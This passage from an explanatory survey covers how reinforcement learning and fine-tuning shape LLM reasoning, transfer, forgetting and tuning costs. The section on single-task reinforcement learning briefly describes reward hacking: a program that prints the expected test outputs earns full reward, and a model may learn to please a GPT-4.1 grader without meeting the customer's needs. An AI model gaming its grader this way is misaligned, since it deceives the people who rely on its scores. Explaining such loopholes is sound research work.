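GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so it reinforces a mistaken step if the final answer happens to be right. It also needs an answer that software can check. Piao and Park tried to address both problems. Their method scores a piece of reasoning by how probable it makes the known correct answer, and gives more credit to the tokens that fit that answer best. On four tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the base model averaged 31.2 percent, training with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards raised this to 34.6, and their method raised it to 37.0.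 The method still requires a reference answer for each training problem.

### Scaling or specialised training in bulk

Reinforcement learning resembles scaling because one algorithm works for any problem with a checker and gives better results with more computation. But people have to supply the problems and checkers one domain at a time. For *Scaling Up RL*, NVIDIA assembled about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, instruction following and 96 kinds of logic puzzle. This is close to specialised training in many subjects at once.

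Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems builds general ability if the gains transfer between subjects, for example if practice in mathematics also improves planning or medical reasoning. If training on each subject improves only that subject, the developer is in effect building many specialists inside one network.

Reasoning training has produced broad but uneven gains in finished models. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pretraining compute to match o1 on a set of graduate-level science questions, although o1's extra training probably added less than 20 percent to the total. In Anthropic's models, roughly half of the comparable gain came from training and half from writing longer answers. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch examined showed essentially no improvement, and the gains were small in creative writing and in guessing where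 a photograph was taken. Epoch also warned that benchmarks tend to use closed questions with checkable answers, the kind this training suits best. Researchers need controlled experiments to separate transfer from direct practice.

### Transfer between domains

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, built GURU, a collection of 92,000 checkable problems covering mathematics, code, science, logic, questions about tables, and simulation (working out what a program does without running it). For each domain, they trained a separate copy of a base model on 3,000 problems, then tested every copy on all six domains. They found similar patterns in Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

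The model improved at mathematics, code and science even when the training problems came from another domain, but it improved little at logic, simulation and tables unless it practised them directly. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the first three benefit from training in other domains because the base model saw so much of them in pretraining, and almost any reinforcement learning can draw that knowledge out. This is a hypothesis, since they did not vary the pretraining, but they cite earlier findings that support it: random or even incorrect rewards improved the maths scores of Qwen models, and worked much less well on other model families.

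Results also depended on the difficulty of the tests and of the training problems. Training in other domains helped mostly with the easier mathematics and code tests. It helped much less with competition mathematics and almost not at all with the ARC puzzles. Restricting the maths training to harder problems raised scores on the 2024 AIME by 5.9 points but lowered them on HumanEval, a test of basic programming, by 9.2.

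Mixing the domains caused little interference. A model trained on all six sets together usually matched or beat the single-domain models in their own domains, although it trained on six times as many problems in total. The team then trained full-size models on the whole collection. The 32-billion-parameter model averaged 54.2 percent over 17 tests, against 47.5 percent for the best comparable open model. It scored 45 percent on a type of logic puzzle where competing models scored about 1 percent, because it had been trained on such puzzles and they had not. On the 2024 AIME, it scored 35 percent, but a competing maths-focused model scored 47.5 percent.

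Two of the 17 tests were outside all six training domains, so they are the best indication of how the models handle unfamiliar tasks. The larger GURU model matched its best rival on one and beat it by 5.5 points on the other. The smaller model was slightly behind its best rival on both. Training on six domains produced large gains within those domains but modest gains at best outside them.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, found that the training method also affects transfer. They tested more than 20 open-weight reasoning models. In most of those that did well in mathematics, the gains did not transfer to other subjects. Models trained with reinforcement learning transferred better than those trained with supervised fine-tuning. Since the models differed in many other ways, the team ran a controlled comparison, training copies of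 Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems with either reinforcement learning or worked solutions from a larger model. Each score below is an average over four tests.

| Type of test | Base model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks needing little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

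(The paper prints the 51.0 as 60.0, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.)

Much of the gain in other reasoning comes from one planning test, where the base model scored 10.7 percent and both trained models scored over 65. Such a large jump under both methods may mean the base model was not giving answers in the required form. Without that test, fine-tuning raised the average by only about 1 point and reinforcement learning by almost 10. The remaining tests cover science, programming and medicine, so this result is compatible with GURU, where scores in science and code also rose after training in other domains.

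Huan and colleagues attribute the difference between the methods to how much each one changes the model. Reinforcement learning, which trains the model on its own attempts, changed the model's next-token probabilities less, and the main shifts were in words that connect an argument, such as "but" and "so".

In *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025) examined the same difference in more detail by writing separate tests for calculation, listing all possible cases, simulating a process, recalling facts and spotting errors. Models trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics had fairly even profiles across these skills, while fine-tuned models had uneven ones. A fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model became about three times as good at spotting errors in mathematics but fell below its base model at listing cases and simulation. Both methods changed about 98 percent of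 the weights by similar amounts, so the difference probably comes from what each method rewards.

This study is only partly independent confirmation, because it reused Huan and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter models and repeated their procedure for the smaller ones. Its results also support a more cautious conclusion about transfer, since the effects of both methods carried over only weakly to tasks that need little reasoning.

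Developers who want several abilities in one model can also train them in sequence. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applied reinforcement learning to fine-tuned Qwen3 models, first for human preferences, then for instruction following, mathematics, competitive programming and finally software engineering. Software can check a maths answer much faster than it can run a program, so training in separate stages avoids delays. It also lets the team choose settings for each subject. Later stages rarely lowered scores on the abilities trained earlier.

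The 14-billion-parameter model gained 11.5 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, reaching 74.6 percent. DeepSeek-R1, the far larger model whose answers it had learned to program from, scored 73.3 percent. On a test of fixing real software faults, it scored 43.1 percent, about the same as a specialised model with 32 billion parameters. It gained only 0.2 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 1.3 on graduate-level science questions. The training sequence produced several strong skills in one model but little sign of general improvement, though tests that depend on knowledge may be poor at detecting better reasoning.

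### Whether the training creates new abilities

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started a dispute over whether this training teaches anything new. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its probability of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a 2 percent chance per attempt becomes 99 percent over 256 attempts.

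Training can raise a model's accuracy on a single attempt while lowering the share of problems it solves at least once in many attempts. Suppose a base model has a 2 percent chance of solving each of two problems, and training raises one chance to 90 percent but lowers the other to zero. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 2 to 45 percent, but the expected share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts falls from 99 to 50 percent.

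Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. The team concluded that reinforcement learning mostly helps a model find solutions it could already produce. Distillation from a stronger model improved performance however many attempts the model had, which suggested that distillation had added new patterns of reasoning.

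A model with hundreds of attempts might guess the right number, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems the base models had solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems in one set. The programming results are also hard to explain by luck, because a program has to pass every test. Their further claim that the trained models' solutions were already likely under the base model has weaker support, since that analysis used only two problems.

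NVIDIA's ProRL project (2025) argued in reply that longer training can extend what a model is able to solve. *Scaling Up RL* describes one such run, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for about 16,000 GPU-hours. Its accuracy rose by 14.7 points in mathematics and 54.8 in logic puzzles. These are single-attempt scores, so they do not directly test Yue and colleagues' claim. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) recounts a more relevant finding, that ProRL expanded the range of solvable problems on puzzles where the base model had done poorly. But NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that ProRL's gains shrank after thousands of steps and that performance sometimes got worse.

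*RL Grokking Recipe* also contains a cleaner test, which uses a family of programming puzzles created by the researchers. A 4-billion-parameter model could not solve any of the puzzles in 128 attempts each, but after reinforcement learning in stages it solved all of them. This is hard to explain as better selection among solutions it could already produce, because a model with even a one-in-a-thousand chance per attempt would be expected to solve about 12 in every 100 puzzles within 128 attempts. The result shows that a model can learn to solve a new kind of problem, but the researchers had to supply 742 training examples of that kind.

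The GURU models gave mixed results. On competition mathematics, the smaller base model caught up with its trained version at 64 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would predict, but the larger base model never did. On the logic puzzles, training extended the range of puzzles that both sizes could solve. Making the trained models' answers more varied also improved their results over many attempts, so Cheng and colleagues advise caution in treating pass@k as a measure of the limit of what a model can do.

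*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains how training could add some abilities while the total falls. If a model solves a problem in one of eight training attempts, its estimated chance of success per attempt is 1/8, which makes its chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts almost exactly 1. More practice on that problem can hardly raise the chance of success within 256 attempts, but it makes the model's answers less varied. In the main experiment, training from the fifth to the twentieth pass through the data raised single-attempt accuracy from 37.3 to 37.7 percent and lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

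During the same training, some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but more problems stopped being solvable. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt would fail 256 times in a row 77 percent of the time, so the base model may already have been able to solve some of the newly solved problems. The team also tried a method that concentrates updates on problems with no success in eight attempts. GRPO gets no training signal from these problems, but this method uses them by making the sampled wrong answers less likely. On the 2025 AIME, the model trained this way solved 63.3 percent of problems within 256 attempts, compared with 53.3 percent for the base model, a difference of three problems. On the other three benchmarks, it roughly matched the base model. All the experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters.

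Some of the disagreement may be about what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning makes long solutions possible by improving small steps the model can already perform. Small gains on each step multiply, as with GPT-3's sums. A model that gets each of 20 independent steps right 70 percent of the time completes the solution about once in 1,250 attempts, but at 95 percent per step it succeeds more than a third of the time. No individual step is new, but the model can now solve problems it almost never solved before. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites experiments in which models learned to combine skills from pretraining, but says it is unclear how far they can learn completely new ones.

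Researchers who study the models' internals also disagree. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* identifies 13 reasoning-related internal features that were absent early in training and present by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes which answers a model gives but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally. The two studies measured different things, so both could be right.

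The sceptics' best-supported point is that reinforcement learning can fail to make any progress if the base model never produces a correct answer. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey that calls the wider dispute unresolved, cites a proof of this for a common family of algorithms. Developers can get around the problem by using easier problems or giving partial credit, such as a reward for each test that a program passes. Both require someone to design a path to the new skill, so reinforcement learning looks more like specialised training as tasks get further from what the model learned in pretraining.

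### Returns to more computation

Performance in reinforcement learning follows a different curve from the pretraining loss. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), by Khatri and colleagues, fits an S-shaped formula to the share of problems solved:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0)/(1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

C is the computation spent on reinforcement learning, R0 is the starting score and A is the ceiling the score approaches. Cmid is the computation at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 20 percent, has a ceiling of 60 percent, and reaches the midpoint at 10,000 GPU-hours, with B equal to 1. It scores 40 percent at 10,000 hours, about 56 percent at 100,000 and just under 60 percent at a million, so the last tenfold increase in computation adds only about 3 points.

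*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover this work, reports that Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Model size had the greatest effect. A much larger model needed only a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute to overtake one with 8 billion parameters, so the return on this stage depends heavily on pretraining. The formula also fit mathematics and code separately when a model trained on both. Khatri and colleagues fitted their curves to held-out problems from the same source as the training problems, so the curves forecast improvement on a known kind of task but don't show whether it transfers to other kinds.

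Later work makes the forecasts look less secure. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that most training runs end long before the curve flattens, so a formula in which each doubling of compute adds the same improvement fits about as well as one that levels off. In mathematics, forecasts from both formulas were reliable up to twice the compute used for fitting, but they varied more in coding and planning.

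Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* used OpenAI's published results to compare giving a reasoning model more reinforcement learning with giving it more computation per answer. The same gain typically took 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning or 100 times as much computation per answer. Ord argued that the early gains from reinforcement learning were affordable only because developers had started from a very low base, and that most later gains would require longer answers, which make every use of the model more expensive.

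In an accompanying essay, Ord extended the comparison to pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute. Other researchers had estimated that a similar gain would take about 1,000 times more computation per answer. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as that, the same gain would take a million times more reinforcement learning compute.

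Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues in response that Ord had few data points on reinforcement learning and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. The millionfold figure combines several rough estimates. Since larger base models learn more from the same training, the exchange rate probably improves as pretraining advances. Ord's argument is more convincing as a warning about repeating the same training on an unchanged base model than as a limit on progress overall.

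### Training skill by skill

Companies now sell practice environments to AI developers for particular kinds of work, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel, two examples given by Dwarkesh Patel (2025) in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. Patel regards this industry as a sign that AI models generalise poorly. He argues that building in these skills beforehand is pointless if the models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that human-like general AI is not close if they won't.

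Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave Patel a similar diagnosis in an interview in late 2025. According to *AI Scaling Limits and the Research Paradigm*, a set of notes, he was concerned that models do very well on graduate-level benchmarks yet fail at basic reasoning, and that too much reinforcement learning may fit them to the benchmarks.

A defender of the method can reply that variety produces generalisation. GPT-3 learned to handle new tasks because its training text contained many kinds of task, and a large enough collection of practice environments might likewise teach a model to handle new tasks that take a long time. Training a model in a particular skill can also be worthwhile even if the model doesn't learn the way humans do, because the developer pays for the training once and every copy of the model has the skill.

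*Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives this reply some support. When the team trained base models only on open-ended requests, such as writing and conversation, with another model scoring the results, the answers grew longer but contained little reasoning. When they added mathematics and science problems, whose answers can be checked, the models began to reason on the open-ended requests as well. To get this result, the team also had to penalise answers that grew longer than the reasoning behind them. Because the models were still trained on open-ended requests, the experiment does not show that reasoning transfers to a kind of task missing from training.

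The GURU results fit Patel's view better, since logic, simulation and tables each needed training problems of their own. But Cheng and colleagues trained on either one domain or all six, never on five with the sixth held back for testing. A direct test of the reply would keep the total number of training problems fixed, spread them over ten, a hundred and then a thousand kinds of task, and measure performance on kinds the model had never trained on. If variety matters, scores on those unfamiliar tasks should rise with the number of kinds. If the scores stay flat, developers will have to keep adding skills one at a time.

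## How a model is tuned for one task, and what goes wrong

A company that needs one skill, such as sorting insurance claims, usually starts from an existing model and tunes it. The cheapest method is to train a small add-on to the model, and the most expensive is to continue pretraining the model on billions of tokens from one field. The methods need different kinds of data, and all of them can damage abilities the model already had.

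### Low-rank adapters

A language model stores most of its weights in large grids of numbers called matrices. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing each matrix W and training only a small correction to it:

W' = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The developer chooses r, called the rank, and usually keeps it small. B starts at zero, so when training begins the model behaves exactly as it did before.

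For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts all 16,777,216 numbers. An adapter of rank 16 has 4,096 × 16 + 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers, or 0.8 percent as many. This mainly saves memory, because training software keeps several extra values for every weight it adjusts. Training GPT-3 with LoRA took about a third of the usual memory. After training, the developer can add BA to W permanently, or keep adapters for many tasks and swap them in and out of one shared model.

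Adapters work with either worked examples or rewards. Google Cloud's *Prepare supervised fine-tuning data for Gemini models* recommends starting with 100 worked examples and says their quality matters far more than their number.

The small size of an adapter also limits what it can learn. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained models on programming and mathematics. Adapters at the usual ranks learned less than full fine-tuning but also forgot less. In *LoRA Without Regret*, Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab (2025) found that adapters matched full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets but fell behind when the data exceeded their capacity. In reinforcement learning, even rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning, probably because each attempt yields only a score, which contains far less information than a worked solution.

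### Full supervised fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight to make the example answers more probable. It uses the same loss as pretraining, but usually computes it only on the answer tokens. Developers typically use hundreds to hundreds of thousands of examples.

The model learns whatever the examples have in common, including their errors and their style. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows, in a simple mathematical model of a classifier, that training can damage earlier predictions even when every example is correct. Fitting the style of the new answers shifts the boundary the classifier had already learned between categories. The proof covers only single-token answers, so it suggests how large models might behave but doesn't prove it.

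Fine-tuning is also poor at adding facts. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, found that a model learned examples containing unfamiliar facts more slowly than other examples. As it eventually learned them, it more often gave wrong answers to questions it had previously got right.

### Distilling reasoning traces

Distillation for reasoning trains a model on a stronger model's full chains of reasoning. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek (2025) compared this with direct reinforcement learning on the same base model, Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters. One copy went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science. The other trained on about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek prepared using R1, its large reasoning model. The scores are percentages for a single attempt.

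| Test | Direct reinforcement learning | Distillation from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

DeepSeek concluded that distillation is the better and cheaper way to improve a small model, but that going beyond the teacher would still take stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. The comparison leaves out what DeepSeek paid to train R1, the teacher model. A developer who can distil from an existing teacher avoids that cost.

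Far fewer examples can be enough. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,000 questions with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models, then selected 1,000 for difficulty, variety and quality. Training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on these took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The model scored 50.0 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 53.3 percent after training on all 59,000, a difference of one problem on a 30-problem test. Training on 1,000 questions chosen at random gave 36.7 percent, which suggests that careful selection mattered a lot, although that gap is only four problems.

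*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reached 57.1 percent on the same test with 817 examples. The team argued that the base model had already learned the mathematics in pretraining, and learned from the examples only how to use it in a long solution. To test this, they trained Qwen1.5, an older model of the same size, on the same examples, and it scored 9.2 percent. The experiment shows that 817 examples are not enough for every model, but it doesn't prove the team's explanation, because the two base models differ in more than their mathematical pretraining.

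Small datasets also leave some of a strong base model's ability unused. A Qwen2.5 model trained on DeepSeek's 800,000 examples scored about 15 points higher on AIME than one of the same size trained on LIMO's 817. Experiments by Gekhman and colleagues suggest that a few hundred examples cannot supply knowledge the model lacks, such as a company's own procedures.

### Reinforcement learning on one task

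A developer using reinforcement learning needs problems and a grader, but not worked solutions. Microsoft (2025) tells its customers to prepare a small, varied set of prompts, start the job, watch the average reward and its variance, and then run the safety and quality tests again.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model on a single problem, and its score on MATH-500 rose from 36.0 to 73.6 percent. One problem cannot teach much mathematics, so most of this gain, including the part due to better formatting of answers, must come from ability the model already had. Random rewards also improved Qwen models in earlier experiments. Both results suggest that a large jump in score may not reflect new skill.

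The method stalls when the model never succeeds, and it also fails when the grader has loopholes. If a grader runs a program on three test inputs, a program that prints the three expected outputs earns full reward. Many commercial tasks have no automatic check. For these, Microsoft lets customers use GPT-4.1 models as graders, but the tuned model may then learn to write answers that GPT-4.1 scores highly even if they don't meet the customer's needs.

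### Continued pretraining

Continued pretraining uses raw text from a field, usually billions of tokens, and needs no labels. It is the best of these methods for adding knowledge. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes training a 7-billion-parameter programming model on another 500 billion tokens, mostly mathematics. The model became much better at mathematics, kept its programming ability and improved on general tests of knowledge and reasoning.

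About 30 percent of the tokens were code and ordinary web text. Mixing in material from earlier training like this is called replay, and *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that replaying pretraining data greatly reduces forgetting. Outsiders rarely have that data, since most open-weight developers publish only the weights. The Jupiter-N team had an easier job because NVIDIA had released the post-training data for Nemotron 3 Super, the model they adapted. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes mixing some of that data with new text generated by the unmodified model. Anyone who can run the model can generate such text.

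Continued pretraining is expensive, and many fields don't have billions of tokens of good text. A developer who starts from a chat model may also have to repeat some of its later training, because training it on raw documents can weaken its ability to follow instructions.

### Losing old abilities

*Specializing Smaller Language Models towards Multi-Step Reasoning* (Fu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) showed early on that a small model can improve at one kind of reasoning while getting worse at others. The researchers trained Google's FlanT5 models, which have up to 11 billion parameters, on step-by-step maths solutions written by GPT-3.5. Accuracy on school maths problems rose by about 10 points on average. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, the models lost their ability to answer by reasoning step by step, and much of their ability to answer directly. The researchers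 attributed this trade-off to a small model's limited capacity, which general training spreads over many tasks and specialised training concentrates on one.

Later evidence partly supports this. When Boizard and colleagues trained their general reasoning student models further on mathematics, those with fewer than 1.5 billion parameters showed signs of forgetting, and the smallest got worse overall. Models with more than 3 billion parameters improved at mathematics and kept their other abilities.

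Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that the training method also affects how much a model's other abilities decline. They tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. They trained dozens of versions with different settings for each of two methods, reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, and compared the best trade-offs each achieved between the new skill and the benchmark scores. As the new skill improved, the benchmark scores hardly moved with reinforcement learning but fell substantially with supervised fine-tuning.

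The team found that they could predict forgetting from how far the tuned model's answers on the new task had moved from the original model's. They measured this distance with the KL divergence:

KL = Σ p(y) × ln(p(y)/q(y))

Here p(y) is the original model's probability of giving answer y, q(y) is the tuned model's, and the sum covers all possible answers. Suppose a question has two acceptable answers and one wrong one, and the original model gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. Reinforcement learning might make the wrong answer rare and keep the ratio between the other two, giving about 0.74, 0.25 and 0.01. Fine-tuning on examples that always use the second answer might give 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01, so the model almost never gives the first answer, which is also acceptable. Both tuned models are right 99 percent of the time, but the KL divergence is about 0.43 for the first and 2.74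 for the second.

The KL divergence accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting across methods in a small image-classification experiment, and 71 percent for the language models. The most convincing test used training labels constructed to solve the new task with the smallest possible divergence. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on answers from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning did as well as reinforcement learning. So the advantage seems to come from the answers a model learns to give, and reinforcement learning keeps the model close to the original because it starts from the model's own attempts.

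*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examines the internal circuits of a model of the same size tuned on science questions, and finds that the KL divergence does not fully predict forgetting. Reinforcement learning preserved more of the circuits that the model had used for its earlier tasks, but the model learned the new task more slowly.

Joshi, Srebro and Malach raised another challenge in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (November 2026). They argued that much of the forgetting blamed on supervised fine-tuning comes from poor choices of learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, and batch size, the number of examples used for each update. They tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and measured how much it gained on the new task and how much it lost on average across nine kinds of ability it already had, including programming, mathematics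 and refusing harmful requests.

On chemistry questions, the settings that scored highest on the new task raised that score by 36.8 points but lowered the score on earlier abilities by 8.5. Gentler settings gained 34.6 points and lost only 1.4. In another experiment, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, fine-tuning with well-chosen settings matched the gain from reinforcement learning with essentially no forgetting. Severe forgetting still occurred with bad settings in a 14-billion-parameter model, so limited capacity cannot be the only cause.

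The earlier result still stands, because Shenfeld and colleagues had also tried many settings and found reinforcement learning ahead. Careful settings also did not always make supervised fine-tuning competitive. On questions from the American bar exam, it gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9, while a method in which the model trains on its own answers, guided by a copy that has seen the correct solution, gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. These results suggest that a developer can avoid most forgetting on some tasks by adjusting the settings, but that on others the choice of method matters. The two findings may also be connected, since smaller updates probably keep the model's answers closer to those of the original model.

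*Forgetting in Language Models* notes that a low learning rate requires many more updates, and so more computation. Longer pretraining may also make forgetting worse. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that a small model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did worse after tuning than the same model stopped at 2.3 trillion. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) suggests that long pretraining makes a model more likely both to learn new features and to forget old ones. If this holds for large models, better-trained general models would be harder to specialise without damage.

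### Memorising a task or learning it

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, tested whether an 11-billion-parameter Llama model could apply a new skill when the task changed, which is a separate question from whether a model keeps its old abilities. One task was a card game in which the player combines four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king each counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt stated the new rule. The other task was navigating a city, with compass directions such as "north" in training and relative directions such as "left" in the test. The success rates below are percentages for the text versions of the tasks under the changed rules.

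| Task | Before | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Navigation (each step) | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |

A score of 1.3 percent on a task the model could previously do probably means it kept giving compass directions regardless of the prompt. That is a serious failure, but a narrower one than being unable to find the way. In the card game, reinforcement learning gained only 3.5 points under the new rule, so "generalizes" overstates that result.

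*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) objects that this comparison used examples without long worked reasoning, and that other studies stopped training early. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, identified another difference, in how much data each method received. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning task. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on these tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Fine-tuning improved mathematics about as much but transferred less well, though it used only one correct solution per problem while reinforcement learning used eight attempts.

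Fine-tuning on about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as reinforcement learning had produced, gave almost as much transfer as reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on all 138,000 attempts, including the wrong ones, gave about as much. A mix of 90 percent attempts from the model trained by reinforcement learning and 10 percent from a larger model gave better transfer than reinforcement learning itself. Hou and colleagues think the larger datasets help because they contain rare ways of solving a problem that are useful elsewhere. Transfer therefore required more examples, even though the base model could already do the mathematics and a few solutions were enough to tune it for that task.

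The best data in this experiment came mostly from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning, so somebody still has to do that training first. Some of the scores also look like formatting failures. One fine-tuned model scored 1.1 percent on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, where guessing would earn about 10 percent. The model must usually have failed to answer in a format the test software recognised.

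Many developers fine-tune a model first and then apply reinforcement learning. Chu and colleagues needed this order because their model would not otherwise give answers in a form the grader could read. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports conflicting results on whether fine-tuning first helps in general. Some teams found that it impaired the later reinforcement learning. Another found that bugs in training software had exaggerated the gains of some alternatives, and that fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning did best once the bugs were fixed.

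### The work behind each task

The training run is often the easiest part of tuning. The developer first needs a test to measure whether training worked, and small tests are noisy. If a model answers 80 percent of 100 questions correctly, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 4 percentage points, so its true ability could easily be 73 or 87 percent. Reducing the standard error to 1 point takes 1,600 questions. The tool-use test that Joshi and colleagues used has only 97. In one of their comparisons, a cautious setting scored 1.03 points lower than an aggressive one, an average of one question per run, but kept 9.27 points more of the model's earlier abilities. A developer who looked only at the new task would have chosen the aggressive setting because of that one question.

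The training examples then need labels. Some tasks produce their own, as when hospital records show which patients came back within 30 days. For others, an expert has to write or grade the answers. Microsoft offers to generate training examples from documents that a customer uploads, which saves labour, but someone still has to check that the examples are right. The examples used for testing must be separate from those used for training.

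The developer also has to check whether tuning has made the model worse at other tasks. Joshi and colleagues found most of this damage in tests where the model has to write something, such as code or a mathematical solution. Scores on multiple-choice tests stayed fairly stable, so a quick check using only those would miss much of the damage. The researchers also looked for warning signs during training, such as how far the weights had moved, but none of the signs they tried distinguished the harmful runs from the harmless ones.

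They did find two ways to reduce the work. Three tests, covering general knowledge, mathematics and refusing harmful requests, led to the same choice of settings as the full set of nine. A simple search procedure needed 4 training runs instead of 21, with no loss of performance on two tasks and a small loss on the third. These shortcuts cover only abilities that have a test. Safety should be checked separately, because Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* that tuning on ordinary, harmless data could make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

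The developer must repeat most of this work for each new base model. An adapter corrects one particular set of weights, so it is useless on another model. The developer can keep the examples and the test, but must train again, choose the settings again and check for new damage. The new general model may also outperform the old tuned one before it has been tuned, in which case the developer has to decide whether to tune it at all.

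Customers who tune a model through a commercial service don't control when it is retired. In a post on Google's developer forum, *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, one customer asked what to do about a product built on a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had scheduled that model's shutdown for 17 June 2026, and customers could not yet tune any Gemini 3 model. Microsoft extended the life of tuned GPT-4o models, saying that not every customer had the capacity to retrain and evaluate in the few months before retirement.

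### Which models customers can tune

In late 2026, the main published options for tuning commercial models don't cover the newest flagships. OpenAI is closing its self-service tuning. It stopped accepting new customers in May 2026, and existing customers won't be able to start training jobs from 6 January 2027. Tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will shut down with their base models on 14 January. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement, so these customers will have to move from a tuned model to a general one or switch to another supplier. OpenAI also scheduled its hosted evaluation tools to close on 30 November, so some customers have to move their tests as well.

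Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service, is offering fine-tuning for longer. It lists October 2027 as the retirement date for tuned GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini models, and existing customers can keep training them until at least April 2027. In May 2026 it also released reinforcement fine-tuning for GPT-5, with restricted access.

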